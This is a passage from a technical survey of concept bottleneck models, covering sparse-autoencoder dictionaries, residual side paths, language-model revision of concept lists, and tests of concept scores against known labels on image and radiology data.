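AnyBottle stayed close to its teacher's accuracy with short lists on most of the data sets. Except on skin lesions, randomly picked units came within a point of the full method's accuracy but needed 1.4 to 5.4 times as many entries, so careful selection mainly shortens the list. The random units still came from a trained SAE, which makes this control easier to pass than one with random directions.

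Hard answers also worked, so the accuracy is less likely to be due to leakage through exact scores. They needed more units on every data set, but accuracy fell by more than two points only on skin lesions, and it rose on dog breeds.

Stammer and colleagues also compare AnyBottle with Label-free CBM, Discover-then-Name and two other systems, and report that AnyBottle uses fewer concepts on all but one data set. Each system used its own image encoder or version of CLIP, so Stammer and colleagues compare each system with a teacher trained on that system's embeddings. This is fairer than comparing raw accuracies, but a weak encoder can make its teacher easier to match.

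Resource-intensive naming methods are practical when there are only a few dozen units. Stammer and colleagues use MAIA, an automated agent that proposes a description of a unit, generates or edits images to test it, and revises it. MAIA still made mistakes. It named one Imagenette unit "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activated the unit seem to show a chainsaw handle. Gas pumps and chainsaws are both Imagenette classes, so this error could seriously mislead someone reading an explanation. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check every name, which is practical for 34 units but hardly so for 8,192.

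### Split concepts and missing parents

The two "bridges" units are an example of feature splitting, in which several units share what people would call one concept. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that "bridge" and "arch" correspond to perpendicular vectors of length one, and that the embedding of an arch bridge is their sum. Rebuilding it with separate "bridge" and "arch" units takes two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ₁. A single "arch bridge" unit, with a vector of length one that points along the sum, needs an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ₁. If arch bridges are common enough to justify a unit, training favours the combined one.

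A user then can't correct the concept "bridge" by changing one score. The split also makes an inactive unit hard to interpret. If an "arch bridge" unit activates in place of a general "bridge" unit, the general unit can stay inactive for a picture that plainly shows a bridge. Researchers call this feature absorption.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied how often general and specific units are active together as a hierarchy would predict. They trained six types of SAE on embeddings of CC3M images and linked units into a hierarchy when activity in one usually implied activity in the other. For a standard SAE on CLIP, the hierarchy contained 2,120 units, but only 80 were on the third level or deeper. An SAE type that trains the same units at several levels of sparsity produced a deeper hierarchy.

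Some of the groups made sense. In one SAE, the "birds" group contained chickens, with roosters, hens and eggs below them. It also contained angels, probably because of their wings. Another group, "pool", contained swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, because the captions used to train CLIP use that word for all three.

Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption. Even when a general and a specific unit were both active, the general unit tended to be weaker when the specific one was stronger. A classifier can learn to allow for this, but a person who sees a low "bird" score next to a high "chicken" score will probably misunderstand it. Forcing the units into a fixed hierarchy during training made parent and child units activate together more consistently, but the parents were then hardly ever more general than their children.

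Adding more units can't always separate a concept from everything else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove when ReLU units can do so. Each unit is active on one side of a hyperplane, so requiring several to be active together marks out a convex region, one without dents or holes. Along a single direction that measures size, one unit can separate "large" from the rest, and two together can separate "medium" by excluding small and large things. No such combination can cover "small or large" without also covering "medium". The result concerns whether suitable units can exist, and training may still fail to find them.

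Results can also change from one training run to the next. When Stammer and colleagues required AnyBottle to match its teacher exactly before stopping, the list for the 15 machine classes averaged 143 units over three runs, with a standard deviation of 66. These runs shared one SAE, so the differences arose in the later steps. Grandien and colleagues trained their SAEs three times and found that the size and shape of the hierarchies barely changed. However, two dictionaries can have the same number of units and levels and still contain different concepts, so researchers would have to match individual units across runs to check whether the concepts are stable.

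### Rebuilding the embedding or predicting the class

Training an SAE reduces the squared error over the whole embedding, so large visual differences count for much more than small ones. Suppose a change of background moves an embedding by 0.3 and a change in the colour of a bird's throat moves it by 0.02. Ignoring the background adds 0.09 to the error, 225 times as much as the 0.0004 added by ignoring the throat. If throat colour distinguishes two species, an SAE with a limited number of units may drop the detail that the classifier needs. An objective based on class labels, such as K-Learned's, has the opposite bias, since encoding the background doesn't improve the objective unless it helps to predict the class.

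AnyBottle can combine the two. Before selecting units, Stammer and colleagues adjust the SAE so that the teacher makes the same predictions from the rebuilt embeddings as from the originals, while still penalising errors in the rebuilt embeddings. The last column of the AnyBottle table gives the results without this step. The adjustment reduced the gap to the teacher from 12.4 points to 2.2 on skin lesions, for which the SAE's training on ordinary web images had prepared it poorly. On flowers, it improved accuracy by three points and shortened the list from 404 units to 166. It brought no clear benefit for dog breeds or for the mixture of animals and machines, because the original SAE already represented those well.

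The drawback is that the dictionary is less independent of the classes. For the four data sets with the longest lists, AnyBottle starts by adding one unit specific to each class. Such a unit may be little more than a detector for "forklift", which would help to explain why short lists work. It would also do well on the consistency measure that Stammer and colleagues use, which rewards units whose most active images resemble one another. Because the method copies the teacher's behaviour, it also copies any shortcut the teacher has learned, such as recognising a boat by the water around it. An SAE trained only to rebuild embeddings can also contain a "water" unit, but a later classifier determines how much that unit affects the prediction, and a person can inspect and change the classifier's weights.

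## Filling the gaps in a written list

SAE units get their names only after training, and the names are often wrong. Some researchers instead start from a written list of concepts and use data to find what is missing. They have added learned vectors to the list, had a language model revise it, and collected questions from the texts they want to classify.

### An unrestricted path beside the concepts

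*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) turns an already trained network into a CBM. Each concept gets a vector in the network's embedding space, which is either CLIP's embedding of a word or the direction that best separates 50 images with the concept from 50 without it. A sparse linear classifier then predicts an image's class from its scores along these vectors.

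If the list isn't good enough, they freeze this model and train a second linear classifier on the whole embedding a to correct its errors. With the concept vectors in C, the concept weights in W and the second classifier in R, the class scores are

W C a + R a

The second term is called the residual.

| Data set | Source of concept vectors | Concepts only | With residual | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
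| CIFAR-10 | Labelled images | 77.7% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Words | 83.3% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labelled images | 52.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Words | 60.0% | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| Birds | Labelled images | 58.8% | 61.0% | 61.2% |

The residual recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it also makes the choice of list nearly irrelevant. On CIFAR-10, the word list was 5.6 points better than the other list when used alone, but only 0.3 points better with the residual. If V is the best linear classifier on the embedding, setting R = V − WC makes the output exactly V a for any list of concepts, even a single random word.

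This also casts doubt on a later baseline. Zhong and colleagues list 57.7% for the residual version on birds and 85.5% for a linear probe, which the residual could have reproduced. The baseline probably used a weaker image network or a poorly trained residual, so outperforming it by a large margin is weak evidence that a method works well.

An unnamed residual path weakens the explanation because it can outweigh the named concepts. Suppose "blue-whitish veil" adds 1.2 to the score for a malignant skin lesion, "irregular streaks" adds 0.8 and the residual subtracts 2.5. The total is −0.5, so the model predicts a benign lesion even though both named concepts point to a malignant one.

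Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual changes predictions mainly when the concepts alone give the wrong class. This improves accuracy, but in those cases the explanation supports a class the model didn't predict. With the labelled-image concepts on CIFAR-100, the 16-point gain means the residual changed the predicted class for at least 16% of the images.

The residual also makes the model harder to correct. In one experiment, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but none of the test photographs did. The researchers set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Across ten such cases, edits like this raised accuracy by 9.3 points without the residual and 5.8 points with it, probably because the residual still contained information about the deleted concept. The difference was much smaller when 30 volunteers chose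 which concepts to delete in nine similar cases. Their edits raised accuracy by 9.9 points without the residual and 9.4 points with it.

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a related test in which researchers corrected individual concept scores. Adding a residual slightly improved the predictions but didn't make the corrections more effective.

### Measuring dependence on the side path

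In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) propose a direct measure of how much a model depends on such a path. They replace the path's output for each image with values that don't depend on the image, such as the output's distribution over the training set. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same. A score of 60% means the concepts alone would have led to a different class for 40% of the images.

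They tested several models with side paths on celebrity photographs and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. They describe post-hoc CBM's residual as a case of the same design but didn't test it. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side path, even in the addition task, where the concepts are the digits themselves and contain everything the model needs.

A side path can help even when the list isn't missing any concept, because the classifier may be too weak to combine the concepts as needed. For example, a linear classifier can't represent the rule "exactly one of two concepts is present", but a side path can supply "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", which the classifier only has to add. Part of the reasoning then happens in the side path, where nobody can read it.

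To fix this, Debot and Marra add a penalty during training whenever the predictions with and without the side path differ. For predicting whether a celebrity looks young, the penalty lowered a linear model's accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. The largest weights then belonged to concepts such as grey hair, whereas many had belonged to unnamed units without the penalty. Linear models lost much more accuracy on the addition task, where they could be accurate or independent of the side path but not both.

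### Res-CBM

Shang and colleagues use unnamed vectors only as a temporary step. Res-CBM starts with a general list of visual concepts and adds words related to the classes from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. It also has a larger pool of nouns and adjectives from descriptions of images. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The system adds a few random vectors to the list. For each batch of images, it first trains the classifier on the named concepts alone, then freezes that part and trains the extra vectors to correct its errors.
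2. It removes one extra vector and creates a new vector v, starting near the average embedding of the named concepts.
3. It trains v to improve classification while staying close to words in the pool, and adjusts the remaining unnamed vectors to fit.
4. It adds v to the named list and repeats the process until no unnamed vectors remain.

The loss for v is

classification loss + 0.1 × (1 − average cosine similarity between v and its five nearest words)

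plus a penalty on the classifier's weights. Using five words worked better than using one, with which v tended to get stuck at the first word it approached. But the similarity term is lowest for a vector in the middle of a group of words, and nothing in the loss makes v equal to any of them. The added names are therefore approximate, unlike K-Learned's.

The next table shows the effect on birds and on five groups of classes from LAD, a data set with human-labelled attributes. All the models use CLIP's ResNet-50.

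| Data | Starting list | After Res-CBM's additions | CBM with human-labelled attributes | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 89.6% | 94.3% |
| Electronics | 77.1% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 86.6% |
| Fruits | 43.6% | 66.2% | 55.4% | 73.9% |
| Hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 33.9% | 49.2% |
| Vehicles | 75.5% | 83.0% | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| Birds | 59.9% | 62.4% | 65.1% | 72.1% |

The additions closed about three quarters of the gap to the linear probe on fruits, but only a fifth on birds. Shang and colleagues suggest that fine-grained tasks need a more specialised pool. This is plausible, since everyday nouns and adjectives rarely describe the difference between two sparrows. The gains on fruits and hairstyles were large partly because the starting list was so poor.

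A small number of additions was enough. The final lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain only 10 and 15 added concepts, respectively. When Shang and colleagues added extra vectors to Label-free CBM's list on CIFAR-10, accuracy stopped improving at around 15. This helps a person checking the list, who only has to inspect the new entries.

Some of the new entries need that inspection. "Rough" helped separate hawthorns from peaches, which visibly differ in roughness. Honeybees were separated from dragonflies partly by "nectar", which is seldom visible in a photograph. The score may reflect the flowers that honeybees visit, in which case the classifier could mislabel a honeybee on a wall.

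Zhong and colleagues' tests of HybridCBM suggest that this is a general problem. The 2025 system also combines written phrases with learned vectors, then translates the vectors into text. The learned vectors improved the fit to the classes, but their names described the photographs less well. HybridCBM was more accurate than LaBo on all six data sets, but on each one GPT-4o judged fewer of its highest-scoring phrases to fit the image. On birds, HybridCBM's accuracy was 84.3% and LaBo's was 82.0%, but GPT-4o judged that only 35.6% of HybridCBM's highest-scoring phrases fit, compared with 58.8% of LaBo's.

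### Revision by a language model

A language model can propose a new question in words, so nobody has to interpret a vector afterwards. But if it is prompted only once for the whole list, it gets no feedback on which questions worked. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) describes BC-LLM, a system in which the model repeatedly revises a list of K yes/no questions, where K is fixed and usually between four and ten.

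Before the first round, the language model writes short keyphrases for every image or text, such as "red head" or "kidney disease". A simple classifier finds the keyphrases that best predict the class, and the model turns them into K starting questions. Each round then replaces or keeps one question:

1. The system removes one question and picks a random half of the training data.
2. On that half, it finds the keyphrases that best predict what the remaining questions miss.
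3. The language model reads these keyphrases and proposes about ten replacement questions.
4. It answers all ten for every training example.
5. The system picks one candidate, favouring those that predict well, and uses the other half of the data to decide whether to accept it.

In the simplest version, with a single candidate, the probability of acceptance is

min(1, P(held-out labels | new list) / P(held-out labels | old list))

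The search always accepts a replacement that predicts the held-out labels better. If a replacement lowers the average log-probability by 0.01 over 100 examples, the search accepts it with probability e⁻¹, or 37%. Accepting some slightly worse questions keeps the search from getting stuck, and deciding on held-out data guards against questions that work only on the examples used to propose them.

The classifier averages the predictions of the lists from the last rounds. A user can see how often each question appears in these lists. In one model for hospital readmissions, "history of drug use" was in 76% of them and "substance dependence" in 6%. These frequencies are useful information about uncertainty, but the full set of lists is a longer explanation than a single list of four questions.

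Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the search settles on the best list even if the language model's proposals are often bad. The proof requires the model to propose a suitable missing question with at least some minimum probability, because more data can't help if the model never proposes the right question.

### The cost and accuracy of revision

The bird experiments used at most 25 rounds. Each round needs one call to the language model per training image, plus one call for the proposals. Including the calls for the keyphrases and the answers to the starting list, the total is about 27 calls per image. Feng and colleagues contrast this with fixed lists, which need answers to hundreds or thousands of questions per image. But much of the saving comes from grouping the questions. Their system asks ten in each call, and a fixed list of 370 questions grouped the same way would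 need only 37 calls per image.

They divided the 200 bird species into 37 tasks, each of which was to tell apart the species in one family. They didn't tell the language model that the labels were bird species, which made it rely more on the data.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 66.5% |
| List proposed once from keyphrases | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| Adding questions after seeing errors | 53.8% | 64.0% |
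| Fixed list of 370 prompted phrases | 55.5% | – |
| CUB's 312 human-labelled attributes | 65.8% | – |
| ResNet-50, last layer retrained | 66.4% | – |

The method in the third row shows the language model a few misclassified examples at a time and asks for new questions, but can't revise the earlier ones. It did worse than a single proposal when using GPT-4o-mini but better when using Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the choice of language model matters a great deal. BC-LLM did best with both. It beat the fixed list by a wide margin, but its 95% confidence interval with GPT-4o-mini (61.4% to 74.7%) includes the results for the human attributes and the ResNet.

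The comparison with the 370 phrases also doesn't isolate the effect of revision, because those phrases came from Label-free CBM's prompts and were written without looking at the images. The single proposal from keyphrases was already 8.5 points better, so about two thirds of BC-LLM's lead came from using the data to write the first list, and the rest from revising it.

To test BC-LLM against a known answer, the researchers generated artificial labels from the answers to five questions about real patient notes, such as whether the patient smoked or was retired. With 400 training notes, BC-LLM predicted the labels as well as a model given those five questions. It also recovered more of the questions than the other methods did, though it kept several versions of the smoking question because the data couldn't distinguish them.

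A hospital's data team then used BC-LLM to add four questions about doctors' notes to an existing model of readmission after heart failure. The model's AUC (the probability that a patient who returns gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't) rose from 0.60 to 0.64, while a single proposal reached 0.59. The gain is uncertain because there were only 500 test patients, and the interval for BC-LLM was 0.58 to 0.70. Four clinicians gave its questions an average relevance of 2.5 out of 3, and no other method scored above 2.1. One question was whether the hospital had scheduled follow-up appointments, which staff could act on.

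BC-LLM keeps most of the readability of a written list. The class labels influence which questions are kept, but the answering model isn't trained on those labels, so the meaning of an answer can't drift towards the class as it can in a jointly trained CBM. The method's weakness is that Feng and colleagues designed it for no more than about 20 questions. They chose bird families because a few questions are unlikely to separate all 200 species.

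### Questions from radiology reports

A large collection of texts can also supply the questions. In *IP-CRR*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2025) used more than 220,000 chest X-ray reports to build a dictionary for classifying such reports. A small language model split the reports' sentences into about 590,000 short facts, such as "moderate size hiatal hernia". The researchers grouped the facts by meaning with k-means, kept the one nearest the centre of each group and removed near-duplicates, which left 520 facts.

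Flan-T5-large, an open language model, labels each fact "yes", "no" or "unknown" based on a given report. The "unknown" label is needed because a radiologist who writes about the lungs may not mention the heart. V-IP then learns which facts to query and predicts whether the patient has a particular condition.

The next table gives average precision for six conditions when the system uses all 520 queries. Average precision is 1 if every report with the condition scores higher than every report without it, and random scoring gives a value roughly equal to the share of reports that have the condition. CXR-BERT is a language model trained on radiology text.

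| Condition | IP-CRR | CBM | CXR-BERT, last layer trained | CXR-BERT, fully trained | Flan-T5 asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.972 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.984 | 0.527 |
| Calcified aorta | 0.578 | 0.345 | 0.361 | 0.992 | 0.073 |
| Support devices | 0.959 | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.445 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.892 | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.964 | 0.380 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.616 |
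| Pneumonia | 0.468 | 0.432 | 0.449 | 0.641 | 0.190 |

IP-CRR did better than the CBM on every condition, but this may be because its classifier is a neural network, while the CBM's is linear. For lung opacity, 30 questions were enough for an average precision of nearly 0.95.

For a calcified aorta, the fully trained CXR-BERT scored 0.992, so the reports contain the necessary information. IP-CRR lost that information either because none of the 520 facts covers calcification well or because Flan-T5 answered wrongly. The first explanation is plausible because k-means ignores the class labels, so it can leave out a rare finding that one diagnosis depends on.

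Flan-T5 also gives wrong answers. In one published example, the radiology report describes a catheter, clear lungs and stable contours in the middle of the chest, but doesn't mention the heart's shape. Flan-T5 answered "yes" to "Normal shape heart?" when the right answer was "unknown". The system correctly predicted that the heart wasn't enlarged, but a doctor reading the explanation would think the radiologist had commented on its shape.

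The questions are easy to read because they come from sentences that radiologists wrote, but some are too close to the diagnosis to explain it. "Moderately enlarged heart shadow" is nearly a definition of an enlarged heart, so a "yes" only repeats the prediction. Ge and colleagues fit the dictionary to the language of the reports and use the class labels only to order the questions and make the final prediction.

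### SAE features as hypotheses about text

HypotheSAEs, a 2025 method by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, uses the class labels earlier, to decide which concepts to name. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues that argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, describes the method's three steps. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selects the units that best predict an outcome, and has a language model name each unit by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't. Each name becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

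In Movva's tests, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. It also did better than selecting ordinary embedding dimensions without an SAE. One likely reason it beat prompting is that a language model can read only some of the texts at once, while the SAE summarises all of them. BC-LLM uses keyphrases for the same purpose.

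Peng and colleagues contrast this with poor results for SAEs when the concept is already known. In a test on 113 yes/no text tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers using SAE units did no better than those using the language model's original representations. In another test with 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained the concept worked better than using an SAE. They conclude that SAEs are better at finding concepts than at detecting them. Movva worked on both HypotheSAEs and the position paper, so independent comparisons would strengthen the case.

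For a concept dictionary, this suggests using an SAE unit to propose a question and then discarding the unit. A language model can answer the written question for every text, and researchers can check whether the answers still predict the outcome. If the unit was misnamed, the predictions will usually get worse, so researchers can catch the mistake before anyone relies on the name. For example, the Imagenette unit that MAIA named after a fuel nozzle would probably have failed this check on photographs of chainsaws.

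The final questions are as readable as those in a written list, and the labels helped choose them. But a statistically significant hypothesis may predict only a small part of the outcome. Headlines about protests could get more clicks on average even if a classifier that used only whether a headline was about protests were barely better than guessing. HypotheSAEs' success at finding individual concepts therefore doesn't show that those concepts together form a sufficient dictionary.

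## Tests against known concept labels

If a written question no longer predicts the outcome, its name was probably wrong, but this evidence is indirect. A more direct test compares each concept score with the true value of the concept. This requires data in which people have labelled the concepts or, better, a program has drawn them into the picture. Most of these tests use written concept names and take the training answers from another model.

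### The Elements experiment

Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes, such as a red striped square. The program that draws each picture also records its shape, colour and texture, so the labels contain no mistakes. With 36 classes, random guessing is right 2.8% of the time.

The researchers trained a small image network on pictures with several shapes, froze it and fitted concept scores on top, using labels from different sources. They then predicted the class of single-shape pictures in two ways. The trained classifier learns from the scores, while the oracle classifier applies the correct rule that "red", "striped" and "square" together mean a red striped square. Only the trained classifier can adapt if the score for "striped" measures something else.

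| Source of the concept labels | Concept answers that were right | Trained classifier | Oracle classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier's accuracy does not show that anything is wrong in the last three rows. The first three rows use Label-free CBM and the last uses VLG-CBM, so the last row differs from the others in both method and labels.

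Grounding DINO's concept answers were 85% right, but the oracle was barely better than guessing. Most of the correct answers are "no" because each picture has only one shape, one colour and one texture. With ten concepts, for example, a model that always answered "no" would be right 70% of the time. The oracle depends on the few answers that should be "yes", and Grounding DINO had trouble detecting most of the concepts, although it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly.

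Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute this to the detector's training on natural photographs, which look very different from geometric shapes on a white background. The 4% is therefore a poor predictor of how well VLG-CBM would do on birds.

A classifier can also use accurate scores in unintended ways. When the researchers fitted concept vectors to the true labels, every concept answer was right and both classifiers reached 100%, but the trained classifier still scored 0.56 on a leakage measure that is zero for the oracle by definition.

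### Random and systematic errors

The noisy labels in the first row did little harm, and a short calculation helps to explain why. Let f be the image's embedding, c* the true label, c̃ the label used for training and ĉ the score the model learns. For a linear concept layer with a standard loss, such as logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to the average of (score − label) × f. Training on the labels c̃ stops when

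E[(ĉ − c̃) f] = 0

At that point, the gradient of the loss for the true labels is proportional to

E[(ĉ − c*) f] = E[(ĉ − c̃) f] + E[(c̃ − c*) f] = E[(c̃ − c*) f]

If the last term is zero, the layer is also the best one for the true labels, even though it was never trained on them. The training labels can be wrong as long as the product of their errors and each number in the embedding averages to zero over the examples.

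Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a picture "boat" whenever there is water. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for water and 0 otherwise:

| Picture | Water (f) | True label | Model's label | Error × f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty lake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Boat on a trailer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average in the last column is 0.25, so the true labels would lower the weight on water. Collecting more pictures with the same kind of error wouldn't help. If the model instead missed boats on lakes as often as it detected ones that weren't there, these errors would cancel.

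Random flips don't meet the condition exactly, because the errors depend on whether the concept is present. If every label has a 25% chance of being flipped, the average label is 0.75 when the concept is present and 0.25 when it is absent. The flips only pull the scores towards 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two cases, which is probably why the concept answers stayed 98% correct. The derivation also doesn't strictly cover Label-free CBM, which uses a different loss.

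The researchers propose measuring how strongly label errors correlate with the network's activations. In their Elements test, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. But the oracle results rank the three in the opposite order. The correlations are very close, and they don't measure the size of the errors, which matters in the gradient condition. The measure can help show that errors are systematic, but it is a poor way to choose between labelling models.

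Comparing concept vectors was no better as a test, because quite different vectors can evidently separate the same pictures. The vectors learned from noisy labels had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 to those learned from true labels, yet their predictions were almost always correct.

The errors were systematic on real birds too. For the first 50 CUB attributes, the mistakes of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with the activations. CUB's labels are unreliable, so some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

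### Expert labels and model-made labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares human labels with model-made ones on three image data sets of increasing complexity, including CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs. It tests LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, giving each system the data set's own list of concepts. The systems therefore use the same concepts on each data set, but they still differ in how they turn labels into scores.

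Concept accuracy was measured by AUC, to avoid rewarding a model for always answering "no". Model-made labels could differ considerably from human ones, even when experts supplied the concept descriptions. Systems often predicted the right class from poor concepts. Higher concept accuracy didn't reliably come with better results on the other measures of concept quality, including leakage.

Their leakage measure starts with the concepts that should be least useful. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, from weakest to strongest. For the first concept, then the first two, and so on, it trains one linear classifier on the true labels and another on the predicted scores. If F is a classifier's F1 score and k is the number of concepts, then

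leakage = Σ max(F_predicted − F_true, 0) / (k − Σ F_true)

Suppose that classifiers using the true labels of one, two and three concepts score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, while those using predicted scores reach 0.8, 0.7 and 0.85. The positive gaps add up to 0.4, and the denominator is 3 − 2.0 = 1, so the leakage is 0.4. A model that scores "young" accurately could still have high leakage if its scores also helped separate men from women.

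One weakness is that the measure compares soft scores with yes/no labels. If a score for "grey hair" reflects how grey the hair is, it may predict the class better than the label does. The measure counts this as leakage, even though greyness is part of what the name means.

### Robots with a known rule

The celebrity labels are human judgments, and nobody knows which attributes a perfect list would contain. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *Measuring What Matters* by using pictures of cartoon robots. A robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent" depending on a weighted sum of its body parts. For example, pointy feet add 8 points towards Glorp, a closed mouth adds 6 and knees subtract 3. The two types are equally common, and an ordinary image network identified 88% of the robots correctly.

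The tests use five concept lists. The first contains seven concepts from the rule. The second, called "discovered", contains what annotators would list after looking at a limited sample of robots. It is hand-crafted, without a sparse autoencoder or other optimisation. The sample has only six of the ten kinds of feet, and the list names those six instead of using "pointy" and "flat".

The researchers then corrected the concept scores for robots whose predicted type was likely to change. The last column gives the accuracy after they replaced all of those robots' scores with true values.

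| Concept list | Training labels | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 concepts from the rule | True | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| 12 "discovered" concepts | True | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same 12 | CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| 12 concepts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | CLIP | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| 12 single words ranked by CLIP | CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With the right concept list and true labels, the corrected bottleneck model beat the ordinary network. With the "discovered" list it didn't, because 40% of the test robots had a kind of foot that wasn't on the list, and correcting the model's answers can't make up for a missing concept. The corrected model identified 77% of the robots with that foot and 92% of the rest.

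Replacing CLIP's scores with the true values made the models less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues instead replaced the scores with the model's own answers, thresholded to yes or no. On the robots they corrected, accuracy fell by 7.8 points with Gemini's list and 5.2 points with CLIP's single words, the same drops as with the true values. The classifier had been using the exact scores, and replacing them removed that information whether or not the new values were true.

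Some of the drop may come from how the researchers made the corrections. These models were Label-free CBMs, whose scores have no natural value for "yes" or "no", so the researchers used the 95th and 5th percentiles of the training scores instead. A score just above the threshold could therefore jump to an extreme value.

Systematic errors also mattered when a model made the corrections. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model that can read images, was right about 80% of the time, as was a simulated expert. With the expert's answers, the models using true labels gained 42% as much as they did with perfect corrections, but with Gemini's answers they gained only 11% as much. The expert made mistakes equally often on every concept, while Gemini was right only half the time about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees,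 the two results reversed.

The pattern was similar on real photographs:

| Data set | Concept labels used in training | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 7 concepts | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions, 7 concepts | CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| 25 bird species, 312 attributes | Mechanical Turk workers | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| 25 bird species, 312 attributes | CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

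The bird figures come from a single run with the workers' labels for each photograph. Mistakes in those labels probably explain part of the drop in the last row, since that classifier had never trained on them. Even so, a user who corrected the model that used CLIP labels would have made it much worse, although it started out more than twice as accurate as the other model.

A second benchmark, on checking Sudoku boards, has a complete written list of 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A concept is true if its row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The researchers let each model leave uncertain boards to a person and required 99% accuracy on the rest. The CBM could decide 79.8% of the boards and an ordinary network only 2.6%, but the CBM had the advantage of also training on the true concept labels.

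Small error rates add up over a long list of concepts like this one. If concept errors are independent, a 1% error rate per concept leaves 24% of boards with at least one wrong concept, and a 3% rate leaves 56%. With blurrier images, the share of boards that the CBM could decide fell to 58.8%.

### Shuffled concepts and revealed concepts

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) reports two tests that don't need a known rule. The first is the control with shuffled concept labels. The second, the oracle-concept test, replaces the model's concept answers with the given labels. If the classifier relies on the concepts, this should help, or at least do no harm.

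On CIFAR-100, Label-free CBM reached 65.3% accuracy with shuffled concept labels and 64.8% with the correct ones. Shuffled labels give the concept layer nothing useful to learn, so its vectors probably end up close to arbitrary, but a linear classifier can still be accurate with arbitrary directions. Shuffling the labels reduced the accuracy of a CBM that passes only yes/no concept predictions to its classifier from 62.0% to 1.0%, which is chance level.

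Revealing all the labels raised the yes/no model's accuracy from 62.0% to 75.1%. Label-free CBM got worse, as it did with the robots. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 of the 143 concepts were revealed, and kept falling after that.

CLIP produced the revealed CIFAR labels, which the paper calls "true". If CLIP wrongly labels a horse photograph "antlers", revealing that label repeats the mistake. These results are good evidence about whether a classifier uses its concept labels, but they can't establish whether the labels describe the image.

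A model can also pass both tests by recognising the species and reproducing its voted attributes, a shortcut that CUB's majority-vote labels make possible. Shuffling would break the link between species and attributes, so the model's accuracy would fall to chance, and revealing the voted attributes would raise its accuracy.

### Learned dictionaries in these tests

For hand-crafted lists, the results depend mainly on where the training labels come from. Corrections generally helped when the labels were true or came from people, though missing concepts limited the benefit. When CLIP supplied the labels, the concept scores were often wrong, and correcting them could do harm. There is much less evidence about learned dictionaries because few of these tests include one.

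LM4CV, which learns a short list of phrases, is an exception. Yan and colleagues (2026), who tested whether its scores depend on the right part of a bird, also compared them with concept labels on six data sets. The next table gives average precision, averaged over the concepts.

| Data set | LM4CV | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Sequential CBM, trained on concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts (PACO-LVIS) | 10.5% | 10.7% | 37.0% | 57.9% |
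| Object parts (Pascal-Part) | 38.1% | 41.5% | 81.0% | 84.0% |
| Architecture (MonuMAI) | 20.8% | 21.3% | 39.9% | 56.9% |
| Computer-generated birds (FunnyBirds) | 22.4% | 22.9% | 89.0% | 66.6% |
| Real birds (CUB) | 18.7% | 18.2% | 19.5% | 28.2% |
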